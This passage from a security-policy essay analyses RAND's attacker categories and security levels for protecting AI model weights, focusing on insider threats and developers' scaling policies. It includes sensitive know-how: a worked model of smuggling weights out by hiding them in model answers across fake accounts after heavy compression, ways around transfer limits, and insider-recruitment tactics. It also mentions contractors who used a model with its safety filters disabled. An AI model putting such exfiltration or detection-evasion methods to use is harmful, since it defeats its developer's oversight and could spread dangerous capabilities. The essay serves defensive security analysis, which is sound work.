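The definitions leave no obvious category for employees with little access, such as a salesperson who cannot read anything about model training. OC1 and OC2 cover people with no access, while the insiders in OC3 have a lot of it.

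Recruited insiders, whom an outside organisation has bribed, pressured or planted, can belong to a higher category because RAND ranks the whole operation. An engineer working alone who copies weights belongs in OC3, but one who copies the same files for a leading intelligence agency is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, even though the employer may see the same behaviour in both cases.

RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights also includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired, so insiders appear in the study both as attackers and as a means of attack. Aldrich Ames, who gave the Soviet Union the names of American agents, was an insider in both senses.

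SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND expects a system to stop insiders. RAND notes that SL2 does not cover insider threats and calls them "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. SL1 and SL2 include some controls that restrict employees, such as logs of sensitive actions and least privilege (giving people only the access their work requires), but a company that reports reaching SL2 is not claiming that it can stop its own staff.

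Despite this omission, RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that companies should put a lot of effort into reducing it. They agreed on this even though only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed specialized in insider threats.

RAND's researchers kept the same five categories, including the clause on insiders, when they studied the security of algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI systems, rather than weights. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts at a workshop which attacks were feasible for each category. The experts rated methods that work through people, such as bribery and coaxing information out of staff, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. They also thought that even an OC1 attacker could exploit former employees.

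This is consistent with the definition of OC1, which rules out existing access, because an amateur without access can still talk to a former employee who had it. The amateur's category depends on the amateur's own resources, not on what the former employee knows.

### What the scores reveal about a lone employee

RAND also scored how feasible each of the 38 methods would be for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores roughly summarize expert opinion. They apply to a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and they account for whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks.

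Each category contains very different attackers, so for each type of attack, RAND gives the category the score of its most capable member.

| Method | Crime syndicate | Lone employee | Score for OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw in software | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Placing a device inside the office | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Neither the syndicate nor the employee is good at both methods, though someone who saw only the last column might think so. Each would probably struggle with a theft that required both. The last column would fairly describe the two working together, as when a syndicate bribes an employee.

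A low score is therefore more informative about a lone employee than a high score. If OC3 scores 1 for a method, nobody in the category, including the employee, is likely to manage it. RAND found eight methods that were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. If OC3 scores 5, at least one kind of attacker in the category can probably use the method, but the score doesn't show which kind.

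The scores also measure whether an attacker could carry out an attack, not whether the attacker would need to. An engineer with permission to copy the weights doesn't need to crack a password, so a lack of skill at cracking passwords would not protect the company. The scores don't give the odds of a complete theft either, because RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. An insider's main advantage is having fewer steps to complete, which scores for separate methods can't measure.

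RAND's rule makes more sense for its main purpose, helping to decide what defences each level needs. A company that wants to stop everybody in OC3 has to prepare for whichever member is best at each attack. Reading the scores as a profile of one attacker would be a mistake.

### Three older schemes

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defence secretary, ranked attackers before RAND did. Its *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) proposed six tiers in January, five months before journalists began publishing Snowden's documents. Attackers in tiers I and II exploit known flaws in software. Those in tiers III and IV can discover new flaws, and those in tiers V and VI can spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in products that their targets will use.

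These tiers do not treat access as a separate attribute. An employee who copies files she has permission to read exploits no software flaw, so Manning would rank at the bottom, if she is ranked at all. Insiders fit more easily into tier VI, where states combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence capabilities. These include recruiting spies, but the rank then applies to the state rather than to the person it recruits.

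IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the computers that control factories and power stations, has four security levels. They share the abbreviation "SL" with RAND's levels but have different definitions. SL1 covers casual or accidental violations. SL2 covers deliberate violations by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. SL3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and specialist knowledge of industrial systems. SL4 covers similar attackers with greater resources and high motivation.

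These levels also leave out access, and they are defined as if motivation rises with resources and skill. Manning spent months copying records with free programs and risked decades in prison. Her means suggest SL2, but her motivation was not low.

NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, comes closest to treating access separately. Under the 2012 edition, assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting on separate scales from very low to very high. The guide also classifies adversaries by type, dividing individuals into outsiders, insiders, trusted insiders and privileged insiders. An assessor could describe Manning as an insider of low capability and Snowden as a privileged insider of moderate capability, without deciding whether either ranks above a criminal gang.

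| Scheme | What determines an attacker's rank | Is access a separate attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | Whether the attacker can use, find or create flaws | No |
| IEC 62443 | Means, resources, skills and motivation | No |
| NIST SP 800-30 | Capability, intent and targeting, rated separately | Yes, as a type of adversary but not as a scale |
| RAND | People, time, money, expertise, infrastructure and access, combined | No, although RAND lists it among the ways attackers differ |

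RAND knew of these alternatives to a single ranking, and noted that general frameworks had moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. It chose fixed levels because organisations that set their own requirements can reach very different ideas of what is secure, which matters more when a theft could harm the public as well as the owner. AI companies were also already planning to match their security to their models' capabilities, and needed levels to do it.

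### The insiders Anthropic excluded in 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been unusually specific about which insiders it promises to stop. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 14 May 2025 applied the "ASL-3" security standard to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as biological or chemical ones. Under that standard, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

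Anthropic's ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, but its list of attackers to be stopped resembled RAND's OC3 and included criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. States that specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope. A footnote also excluded much of the risk from employees, since Anthropic promised to reduce only "basic" insider risk and left out insiders who were "sophisticated" or compromised by a state.

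Anthropic defined "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders by their access, although the words suggest a ranking by skill. A basic insider has no access, even temporary, to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. An engineer who could barely write a script would therefore count as sophisticated if the job came with such access.

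Manning, Snowden and Ding all had jobs that let them read most of what they took. Someone with the same kind of access to model weights would be a sophisticated insider, a group that Anthropic's promise excluded. The promise covered employees who would first have to gain access that the company had withheld, as Schulte did at the CIA.

According to Anthropic (2026), the earlier policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the revised policy excluded insiders who were either highly sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have affected few employees, but those employees had the most direct access to the weights. Eight days after the revision, the company first applied the standard when it released Claude Opus 4.

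Anthropic justified the change by saying that its main concern about weapons was that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not change the risk much. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but with those models Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

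The number of people who might end up with the model matters more than the number who could steal it. The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, because anybody can try one and only a few people can copy the weights. But Manning was one person, and WikiLeaks made what she took available to everyone. Published weights would be harder to use than published cables, since running a leading model takes expensive hardware, but a single leak could still supply many organisations.

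In October 2024 Anthropic had announced plans that would make theft harder for the excluded employees too, by removing permanent, high-level access to the weights and granting temporary access only with a colleague's approval. An employee who could ask for temporary access would still have been "sophisticated" under the 2025 definition, and Anthropic did not promise that these measures would be enough to stop such a person.

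### What replaced the exclusion

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope. The company now finds fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about safety and the kinds of attacker it should address.

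Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It does not say that these protections now extend to the insiders it excluded in 2025.

The policy does cover those insiders at its highest threshold, which applies to AI that could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not use it to greatly increase catastrophic harm. It expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive.

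This covers far more insiders than the 2025 standard did, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone, because less careful competitors might overtake it. It does commit that, if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead in building AI this capable, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk was contained.

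The recommendation is also about catastrophic harm, not theft as such. An engineer who took the weights to a rival company might give away Anthropic's most valuable secret without making a catastrophe much more likely. An insider might also do great harm without copying anything, by misusing an internal version of a model with fewer restrictions than the public one.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic counts AI systems as insiders here, which CISA's guide does not. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are public targets, which the company says are not hard commitments.

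Anthropic now aims to guard against the insiders with the most access, but it has not unconditionally promised to stop them from stealing the weights. The 2025 policy was less ambitious but clearer about who it covered.

A 2026 incident involved people at the other end of the range. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, and used the models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, which they could use for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, as Google did with Ding, and cut it off within 90 minutes.

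The contractors had some access, though apparently not to the weights, and used it to gain more. They would probably have been "basic" insiders under the 2025 policy, if it counted a supplier's staff as insiders. In RAND's scheme they are as hard to place as the salesperson.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the kinds of security controls that OpenAI expects to have for its more dangerous models, including least privilege, but does not rank attackers. The list is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't establish which insiders the controls are supposed to stop.

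Google DeepMind relied more directly on RAND in the 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help people make biological or chemical weapons. It recommended SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

If SL2 means what RAND meant by it, the recommendation for models that could help make weapons does not cover insiders. An engineer with Ding's kind of access to the weights would fall under SL3's threat model, not SL2's. Google may well protect its models better than SL2 requires, and its monitoring of staff already went beyond the basics when Ding worked there.

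## Can a single ranking of attackers include insiders?

RAND puts lone employees and crime syndicates in the same category, OC3, although each can do things that the other can't. Unlike some differences within a category, this one is a problem, because having access does not make a person more skilled or better funded.

### Profiles instead of ranks

Suppose we score each attacker from 0 to 5 on each of three attributes: skill, access and resources. Access means the permission an attacker already has to reach the model weights when the attack begins, and resources means money, time and people. One attacker outranks another only if it scores at least as high on all three attributes and higher on at least one. The scores below are invented.

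| Attacker | Skill | Access | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Junior employee who can read the weights | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Crime syndicate | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| State agency with nobody inside | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| State agency that has recruited an engineer | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The junior employee outranks the hobbyist because they have equal skill and resources, but the employee has more access. The syndicate also outranks the hobbyist, but it has more skill and resources than the employee and less access, so neither the syndicate nor the employee outranks the other. Mathematicians call such a pair incomparable. Manning and the hackers who breached OPM are a real example.

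In a total order, such as the whole numbers, one of any two different items always outranks the other. A partial order can include pairs in which neither item outranks the other. A list of numbered tiers is a total order of the tiers, so it works best when the attackers themselves can be totally ordered.

RAND's outside attackers can be put in a single ranking. At each step from OC1 to OC5, they have more money, time and expertise, and at least as many people. The ranking fails only when it includes someone with access.

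The employee and the syndicate don't belong in the same tier, even if neither outranks the other. If they were tied, any attacker who outranked one would also outrank the other. But the state agency with nobody inside outranks the syndicate and not the employee, who has access that the agency lacks.

Adding up the scores doesn't help much either, because the order depends on how much weight the scorer gives to access. The employee gets 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and the syndicate gets 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, but if access counts double, the employee gets 10 and the syndicate still gets 7.

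Even a single score for access is a simplification, because a person's access varies from one resource to another. Bishop and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated the harm that different groups of users could do. They described it as a list of separate harms instead of a single total, and found that an organisation may be unable to minimise all of them at once. Its managers then have to decide which harms matter most.

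A company could instead rank attackers by their chance of stealing the weights, which is a single number and so gives a total order. But that order depends on the company. At a company that keeps its software well patched and lets engineers copy the weights freely, an employee might succeed 60% of the time and a syndicate 10%. At a company with badly flawed software and strict limits on copying, an employee might succeed 5% of the time and a syndicate 40%. Each ranking is correct only for its own company, so neither would work for a scheme meant to cover every AI company.

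### Nested categories depend on recruitment

RAND calls its categories "monotonic" because each includes the capabilities of those below it. Since OC3 includes insiders with significant access, an OC4 operation must have that access or be able to get it.

In the table of profiles, a state agency that has recruited an engineer outranks the junior employee, but an agency with nobody inside does not. So the nesting holds only if a state can reliably recruit an insider.

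RAND's definitions make this fairly plausible. The 100 people in an OC4 operation include specialists in human intelligence, the work of getting secrets through people. OC5 operations have "access developed over decades", though not necessarily inside any particular AI company. Unlike the definitions for weaker outsiders, those for OC4 and OC5 don't rule out existing access.

RAND's feasibility scores cover three ways of gaining help from an insider.

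| Method | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or persuasion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a chosen candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

According to RAND, a score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. A leading state-sponsored group, with a score of 4 for bribery, would therefore fail 20–40% of the time. An employee who already has access doesn't face the risk of a failed bribe.

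The group could try more than one method. If bribery and extortion each had a 70% chance of success and the results were independent, at least one would work 91% of the time. The results are probably not independent, because an employee who reports a bribe alerts the company. The scores are also for a company with only basic security and count partial progress as success, so recruiting an engineer who can copy the weights must be harder than they suggest.

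RAND argues that recruitment is easier than most people imagine. A recruiter can hide who they work for and invent a cause that suits the employee. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for instance, might help a group that claims to want to slow it down. Cuba recruited Ana Montes by appealing to her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she spied inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. A blackmailer can start by asking for a small favour, such as a copy of one file, and then threaten to expose the employee for doing it.

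Getting a candidate hired costs more and takes longer, but can provide more reliable access. Marcus Klingberg rose to deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research while passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. An OC4 operation lasts about a year, which leaves little time for a new employee to be trusted with anything important. An OC5 operation lasts years, which may explain much of the gap between the OC4 and OC5 scores. States can save time by using agents they have already trained, since many employers look for similar people.

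So RAND's premise is sound for OC5 and probably sound for OC4. RAND also scores crime syndicates about as high as leading state groups at bribery and extortion. This supports grouping syndicates with insiders, because a syndicate can often bribe or coerce an insider.

An insider who acts alone poses a different problem for an employer than one recruited by a state. Recruitment requires contact, and a company can train its staff to report suspicious approaches. Manning went to WikiLeaks herself, and there is no public evidence that anyone recruited Snowden. Being able to stop a state, the higher-ranked attacker, from gaining inside access therefore does not guarantee that a company can stop a lone insider, who is ranked lower. Even if no state could bribe or threaten the company's staff, or plant someone among them, the company could still lose its weights to somebody like Manning.

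RAND's cumulative security levels avoid this problem. A system at SL4 also has SL3's controls on insiders, so it does not matter whether a state operation outranks an employee. The problem returns when a company treats success against strong outsiders as evidence that it can stop insiders. If the best hackers available failed to break in during a test, the company would still learn little about what one of its engineers could steal.

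### RAND's defence of a mixed category

RAND knew that OC3 was its most diverse category. It grouped insiders with criminal groups because the cost of robust defences against each was "comparable", even though the measures only partly overlap. Its SL3 benchmark, the list of measures it expects at that level, contains every measure needed against either group.

This is a good answer to the argument from profiles. If the categories rank attackers by the cost of stopping them, two very different attackers can belong in the same category. Each cost is a single number, so it makes sense to put all attackers in one order. A company that implements the whole benchmark also has defences against both groups, whichever is more capable.

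RAND's case is stronger because some of the same measures work against both insiders and outsiders. Limits on what an employee's account can do also restrict a hacker who has taken it over, as hackers did with a contractor's login at OPM. RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or capabilities, whether from working there, knowing of a secret flaw, or having studied the system for longer than its developers. What these attackers do on a computer system can look much alike.

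How close the two costs are is a matter of judgement. RAND developed its benchmarks by repeatedly consulting experts, who did not fully agree about SL3. Some thought it should be slightly stricter, others slightly looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. These modest disagreements don't suggest that defending against insiders costs far more or less than defending against syndicates.

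### A half-built SL3

RAND's argument works for a company that has finished SL3 but is much weaker for one that is still building it. Suppose one defence stops only the syndicate, another stops only the employee, and each costs 10 units.

| Spending | Crime syndicate | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units on the defence against outsiders | Stopped | Unopposed |
| 10 units on the defence against insiders | Unopposed | Stopped |
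| 20 units on both | Stopped | Stopped |

Two companies that have each spent 10 units on a different defence are equally far from SL3, but they have opposite weaknesses because neither defence can substitute for the other.

Suppose, more realistically, that 4 of the 10 units needed against each attacker pay for measures that work against both. SL3 then costs 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 units. A company that has spent 10 units on stopping the syndicate has paid for five-eighths of SL3, but for only 4 of the 10 units it needs against the employee. If the employee can get past the shared measures, the other 6 units the company spent do nothing to stop the theft.

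RAND accepts the principle behind this example. It warns that more spending against one kind of attack, such as running unauthorised code, does not make up for gaps elsewhere, such as in defences against human intelligence. It generally recommends completing one level before starting the next, which is sensible but leaves open which part of SL3 to build first. A company that looked at Verizon's figures might well start with outsiders. Until it finished, it could truthfully report that it had reached SL2 and done most of the work for SL3, even though its own engineers could still copy the weights.

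Google DeepMind has adopted such an in-between level. The previous edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help people make weapons. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the edition published in April 2026 raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

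Those two groups make up OC3, so Google DeepMind has dealt with the most obvious gap in its earlier recommendation. But people outside the company can't tell from a plus sign how far it has gone to protect against either group. The sign could mean strong protection against syndicates and a little against insiders, or the reverse.

A company can also adopt RAND's levels without adopting its full list of measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as saying it had aligned itself with RAND's security goals and principles rather than the benchmarks. RAND allows this, since it offers the benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance standard. But the benchmarks, not the goals, combine the measures against insiders and outsiders, so a company that adopts only the goals has to make sure for itself that it has covered both groups.

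### When OC3 becomes a measure of resources

A single ranking can also mislead people about who belongs in a category. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies. In the September 2025 edition of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of OC3 groups.

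That is a fair description of a small terrorist cell trying to hack Google, but not of everyone with few resources, because an insider with hardly any still belongs in OC3. Google DeepMind's conclusion may still be right, since very few would-be terrorists work on its models. But whether it is right depends on whom the company employs and what those employees can access, not on how much money they have. An employee with no interest in weapons could also leak the weights to people who want to build weapons.

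### Three ways to fix the ranking

The simplest remedy is to keep the tiers and require every measure in them, as RAND's benchmarks do. This preserves a vocabulary that governments and companies already share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, explains in half a sentence that some developers commit to securing their weights against "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", which is almost exactly RAND's title for OC3. The drawback is that a tier's label is accurate only once all its measures are in place. Companies could reduce this problem by reporting their progress against insiders and outsiders separately.

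A more thorough solution is to give insiders a separate scale, which is possible if the scale covers access to one resource. For model weights, it might run from employees who have no access, to those who can request it, to those who can use the weights but not copy them, to those who can copy them. Anthropic's 2025 distinction between "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders was a cruder, two-step scale of this kind.

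In a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate security levels for model weights and algorithmic insights, and suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on the first and level 2 on the second. They did not split the categories of attacker, but their report shows that a company can describe its security with two numbers and still use the five-level format.

Using separate scales for outsiders and insiders quickly adds complexity, since five categories of outsider and four of insider give 20 combinations. Separate scales can also hide the danger of outsiders and insiders working together. A company might stop every syndicate that attacks from outside and every employee who acts alone, and still lose its weights to a syndicate that bribes an engineer.

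Zhang goes further and proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. With only three grades for each, there would be 3⁶ = 729 possible profiles. None of the six covers the access an attacker already has. That omission makes sense for Zhang's main subject, the misuse of models whose weights anybody can download, but a profile of Manning, Snowden or Ding would leave out the most important fact about them.

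Letting everybody choose their own attributes also carries a risk. Zhang compares this to ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. A 2022 study found that the scores from six major rating agencies had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies chose to measure different things. This supports agreeing on a list of attributes, but it does not show that the list should have only one item.

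The third option is to keep RAND's tiers and state for each tier whether the attacker has inside help. A company could report that it expects to stop an OC4 operation without inside help, but not one helped by an engineer who can copy the weights. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does something similar for a model of an AI laboratory. The laboratory's security is designed to resist non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". Its threat model, the set of attackers it plans for, excludes states and sophisticated insiders.

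That two-sentence description is clearer than most tier labels, but "unsophisticated" is a poor word choice. Some readers will think it means an employee with little skill, although Anthropic's 2025 policy used "sophisticated" to describe access. It would be more useful to name the access, as in "an employee who can copy the weights without anyone's approval".

| Remedy | What it makes clearer | What it costs |
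|---|---|---|
| Keep the tiers and require every measure | Who a finished level is meant to stop | A partly built level can still leave insiders unopposed |
| Add a separate scale for insiders | How much access an employee can have and still be stopped | More combinations, and joint attacks need separate treatment |
| State whether each tier assumes inside help | Whether a claim covers a recruited insider | One more sentence for each tier, and careful wording |

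The third remedy seems to offer the best trade-off. RAND's ranking already works for outsiders but leaves out one attribute, inside help, so adding it fixes most of the problem. This also covers joint attacks, which separate scales can miss. Marking each of the five tiers as with or without inside help gives ten possible descriptions, far fewer than Zhang's scheme would.

The case against it is that every added detail makes companies harder to compare, which is partly why RAND chose fixed levels. A company could also hide an awkward exclusion in a long list of assumptions, which is a good reason to standardise the wording.

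Developers describe attackers less uniformly than a shared set of tiers suggests. In Zhang's survey, one developer, Magic, described an attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others referred to "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" attackers without defining either term, and some described no attacker. A standard sentence about inside help would make the policies easier to compare.

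## How far do these cases apply to AI model weights?

Manning, Snowden and Ding copied documents, which are small and which people have to read to use. Model weights are enormous files of numbers that hardly anybody reads. Both differences can make weights easier to protect than documents, but only if a company takes advantage of them.

### Using a file without reading it

Manning had to see a report to do her job, and she could copy whatever she could see. Weights are different because a program can load them, run the model and return only its answer. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file, so a company can give staff a restricted interface that lets them use the weights without copying them.

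Many people already use models this way. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, and David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. An unauthorised group had reportedly been using the model too, through a vendor's systems. Such access lets people run a model without getting a copy of it. The developer can also cut it off, whereas nobody could cut off access to Manning's cables once WikiLeaks had them.

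Access to model weights inside AI companies may be much wider than it needs to be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams help to build it. This resembles the secret network Manning used, where hundreds of thousands of people could read cables that few of them needed. The analogy with documents is therefore strongest at a company where staff who only need to use the weights can also read them.

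### Six seconds or 23 days

According to the Justice Department, Ding stole more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets. If a page of plain text takes up 3 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes. A connection that carries 1 megabyte per second would move them in 6 seconds. At that speed, two terabytes of model weights would take about 23 days.

Ding's notes included screenshots, which are much larger than text. The second row of the table is therefore based on 500 kilobytes for each of the 14,000 pages he uploaded, which is probably too high.

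| Material | Assumed size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 1 gigabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 6 seconds | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 14,000 pages with screenshots | 7 gigabytes | About 2 hours | 7 seconds |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | About 23 days | About 33 minutes |

The figure of 2 terabytes is an assumption, because RAND's estimate that leading models take up terabytes dates from 2024 and developers rarely publish the sizes of their best closed models. The argument would change little if the real figure were several times larger or smaller.

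*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights as one of a defender's two main advantages. The other is that a server running a model does predictable work and sends out predictable data, mostly text, so anything else looks suspicious.

But size protects the weights only if the slow connection is the only way out. Someone who can attach a portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second could copy them in about half an hour. Another copy, such as a backup or one that a research team keeps for experiments, may be on a machine with no transfer limit. An administrator may also be able to raise the limit by changing one setting, which might take no more skill than their ordinary work. Raising it from 1 megabyte per second to 1 gigabyte per second would cut the transfer time from 23 days to 33 minutes.

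There may be a precedent for an insider taking this much data, since the CIA's highest estimate for Joshua Schulte's theft was 34 terabytes.

A 23-day transfer gives defenders time to notice it, but that helps only if they are watching. Manning's download of the cables ran for 13 days without interruption, and Google missed Ding's main uploads for 19 months.

Some warnings do not account for how much larger model weights are than documents or code. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses the theft of weights and then says that one compromised insider could remove years of research "in minutes". This is true of documents and code, but moving 2 terabytes of weights in ten minutes would take a connection of more than 3 gigabytes per second, which only a minority of insiders will have.

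### Can a thief shrink the file?

A thief could also compress the weights before sending them. Developers already do this to run models more cheaply, often storing the weights at a half or a quarter of their original size. A thief can compress them further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work well right away. The thief can repair it with more training after the theft.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculated how much this would help an attacker who had taken over a server running a model about the size of GPT-4. They assumed 1.8 trillion numbers at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The server sends out only answers to users, so the attacker opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers. The time this takes in days is

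T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

Suppose each user receives 240,000 bits of text a day, the attacker has 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. These are the researchers' figures, with the last two at the top of their range. The attacker could then steal 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes, a day. Stealing the full model would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years, but compressing it to 1/32 of its size would cut that to about 188 days. If the defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of days the theft takes. Compression raises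 that chance from about 0.2% to 83%.

If each user also receives one image a day, the time falls from about 118 days to fewer than 4.

The 32-fold compression is the weak point, because the researchers tested compression only on much smaller models. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about 14-fold, then trained it further to repair the damage. Its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At about 28-fold, the closest they came to 32-fold in these tests, it scored 48.4%, while guessing would score about 25%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, at roughly 11-fold compression, though that model received only a twentieth as much repair training.

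Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, based on their finding that the weights in a model with 70 billion weights stayed close to their original values even at 160-fold compression. However, they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. Fourteen-fold compression by a thief therefore seems plausible, but anything near 100-fold is speculative.

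Even 14-fold compression would cut the 23 days in the earlier example to less than two. That reduction matters most to outsiders and to employees who work remotely. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an insider on the premises, who could put the weights on a USB drive, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* excludes uploads through a developer's laptop and the theft of the device itself. The studies are useful for judging how well the size of the weights protects a company from hackers, but compression may not matter to an insider who has an easier way to take them.

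### Which insiders could copy the weights?

Seniority is a poor guide to who could steal weights. A chief executive may have no account on the machines that store them, while a fairly junior engineer may control those machines. Each role's access varies by company, so the table shows at best what is typical.

| Insider | Probable reach | Most similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher with permission to read the weights | Can open and copy the file, but not change the limits on it | Manning |
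| Engineer who builds the systems that run models | Can often read the weights, and knows how to use them | Ding |
| Infrastructure engineer or administrator | Controls the storage, and perhaps the transfer limits and logs | Snowden |
| Cloud provider's staff | May control machines that the AI company rents | Snowden |
| Data centre technician | Can touch the drives, but may have no account | None of the three |
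| Contractor who only uses the model | Can ask it questions | None of the three |

The administrator is probably the most dangerous of these. Someone who moves models between data centres has the same excuse for large transfers that Snowden had, and may routinely move 2 terabytes in a day. Snowden also worked for outside firms, as a cloud provider's staff do. An AI company can't vet those staff itself and has to rely on the provider to do it.

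Manning's case applies well to a researcher whose ordinary account can read the weights and who also has a way to get them out. A rewritable disc was enough for Manning's war reports, but carrying out 2 terabytes of weights on the same 700-megabyte disc would take almost 3,000 trips.

Ding's method would not work for model weights, because terabytes of data are too much to paste into a notes program. His position is more relevant, because he wrote software for the chips that run Google's models, wanted to start a company, and had the expertise to use stolen weights. An engineer like him would need another way to copy the weights, but would probably know where to look for one.

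The technician, by contrast, has access to the drives but may not have permission to read them. If the company encrypts its drives, a stolen drive is useless without the key, so the technician would need help from a colleague who has it.

*AI Security Priorities* also warns about people who get remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some use "laptop farms", rooms full of company laptops that workers elsewhere control over the internet. These remote workers can have an engineer's account but can't walk into a data centre with a drive, so limits on network transfers work better against them than against most insiders.

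### Running a stolen model

Anyone who can read a stolen diplomatic cable can use it, but a thief with a model's weights also needs the model's architecture, software to run it, and a lot of expensive hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2 terabytes of weights would take at least 25 of them, and running the model would take more. Newer chips have more memory, and compressing the weights also reduces the number of chips needed.

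Many lone employees would lack the chips to run a leading model at home, but they could still pass it on. A state or a large company already has the chips, and smaller groups can rent them.

Stolen weights would also have been easier to use than Ding's documents. To use the documents, Zhisuan would have had to build a supercomputer and then train a model on it.

### How LLaMA and a Mistral model leaked

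The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French AI company Mistral. The two statements are compatible if "theft" means taking weights that the developer had not shared, because Meta and Mistral had both given copies to outsiders.

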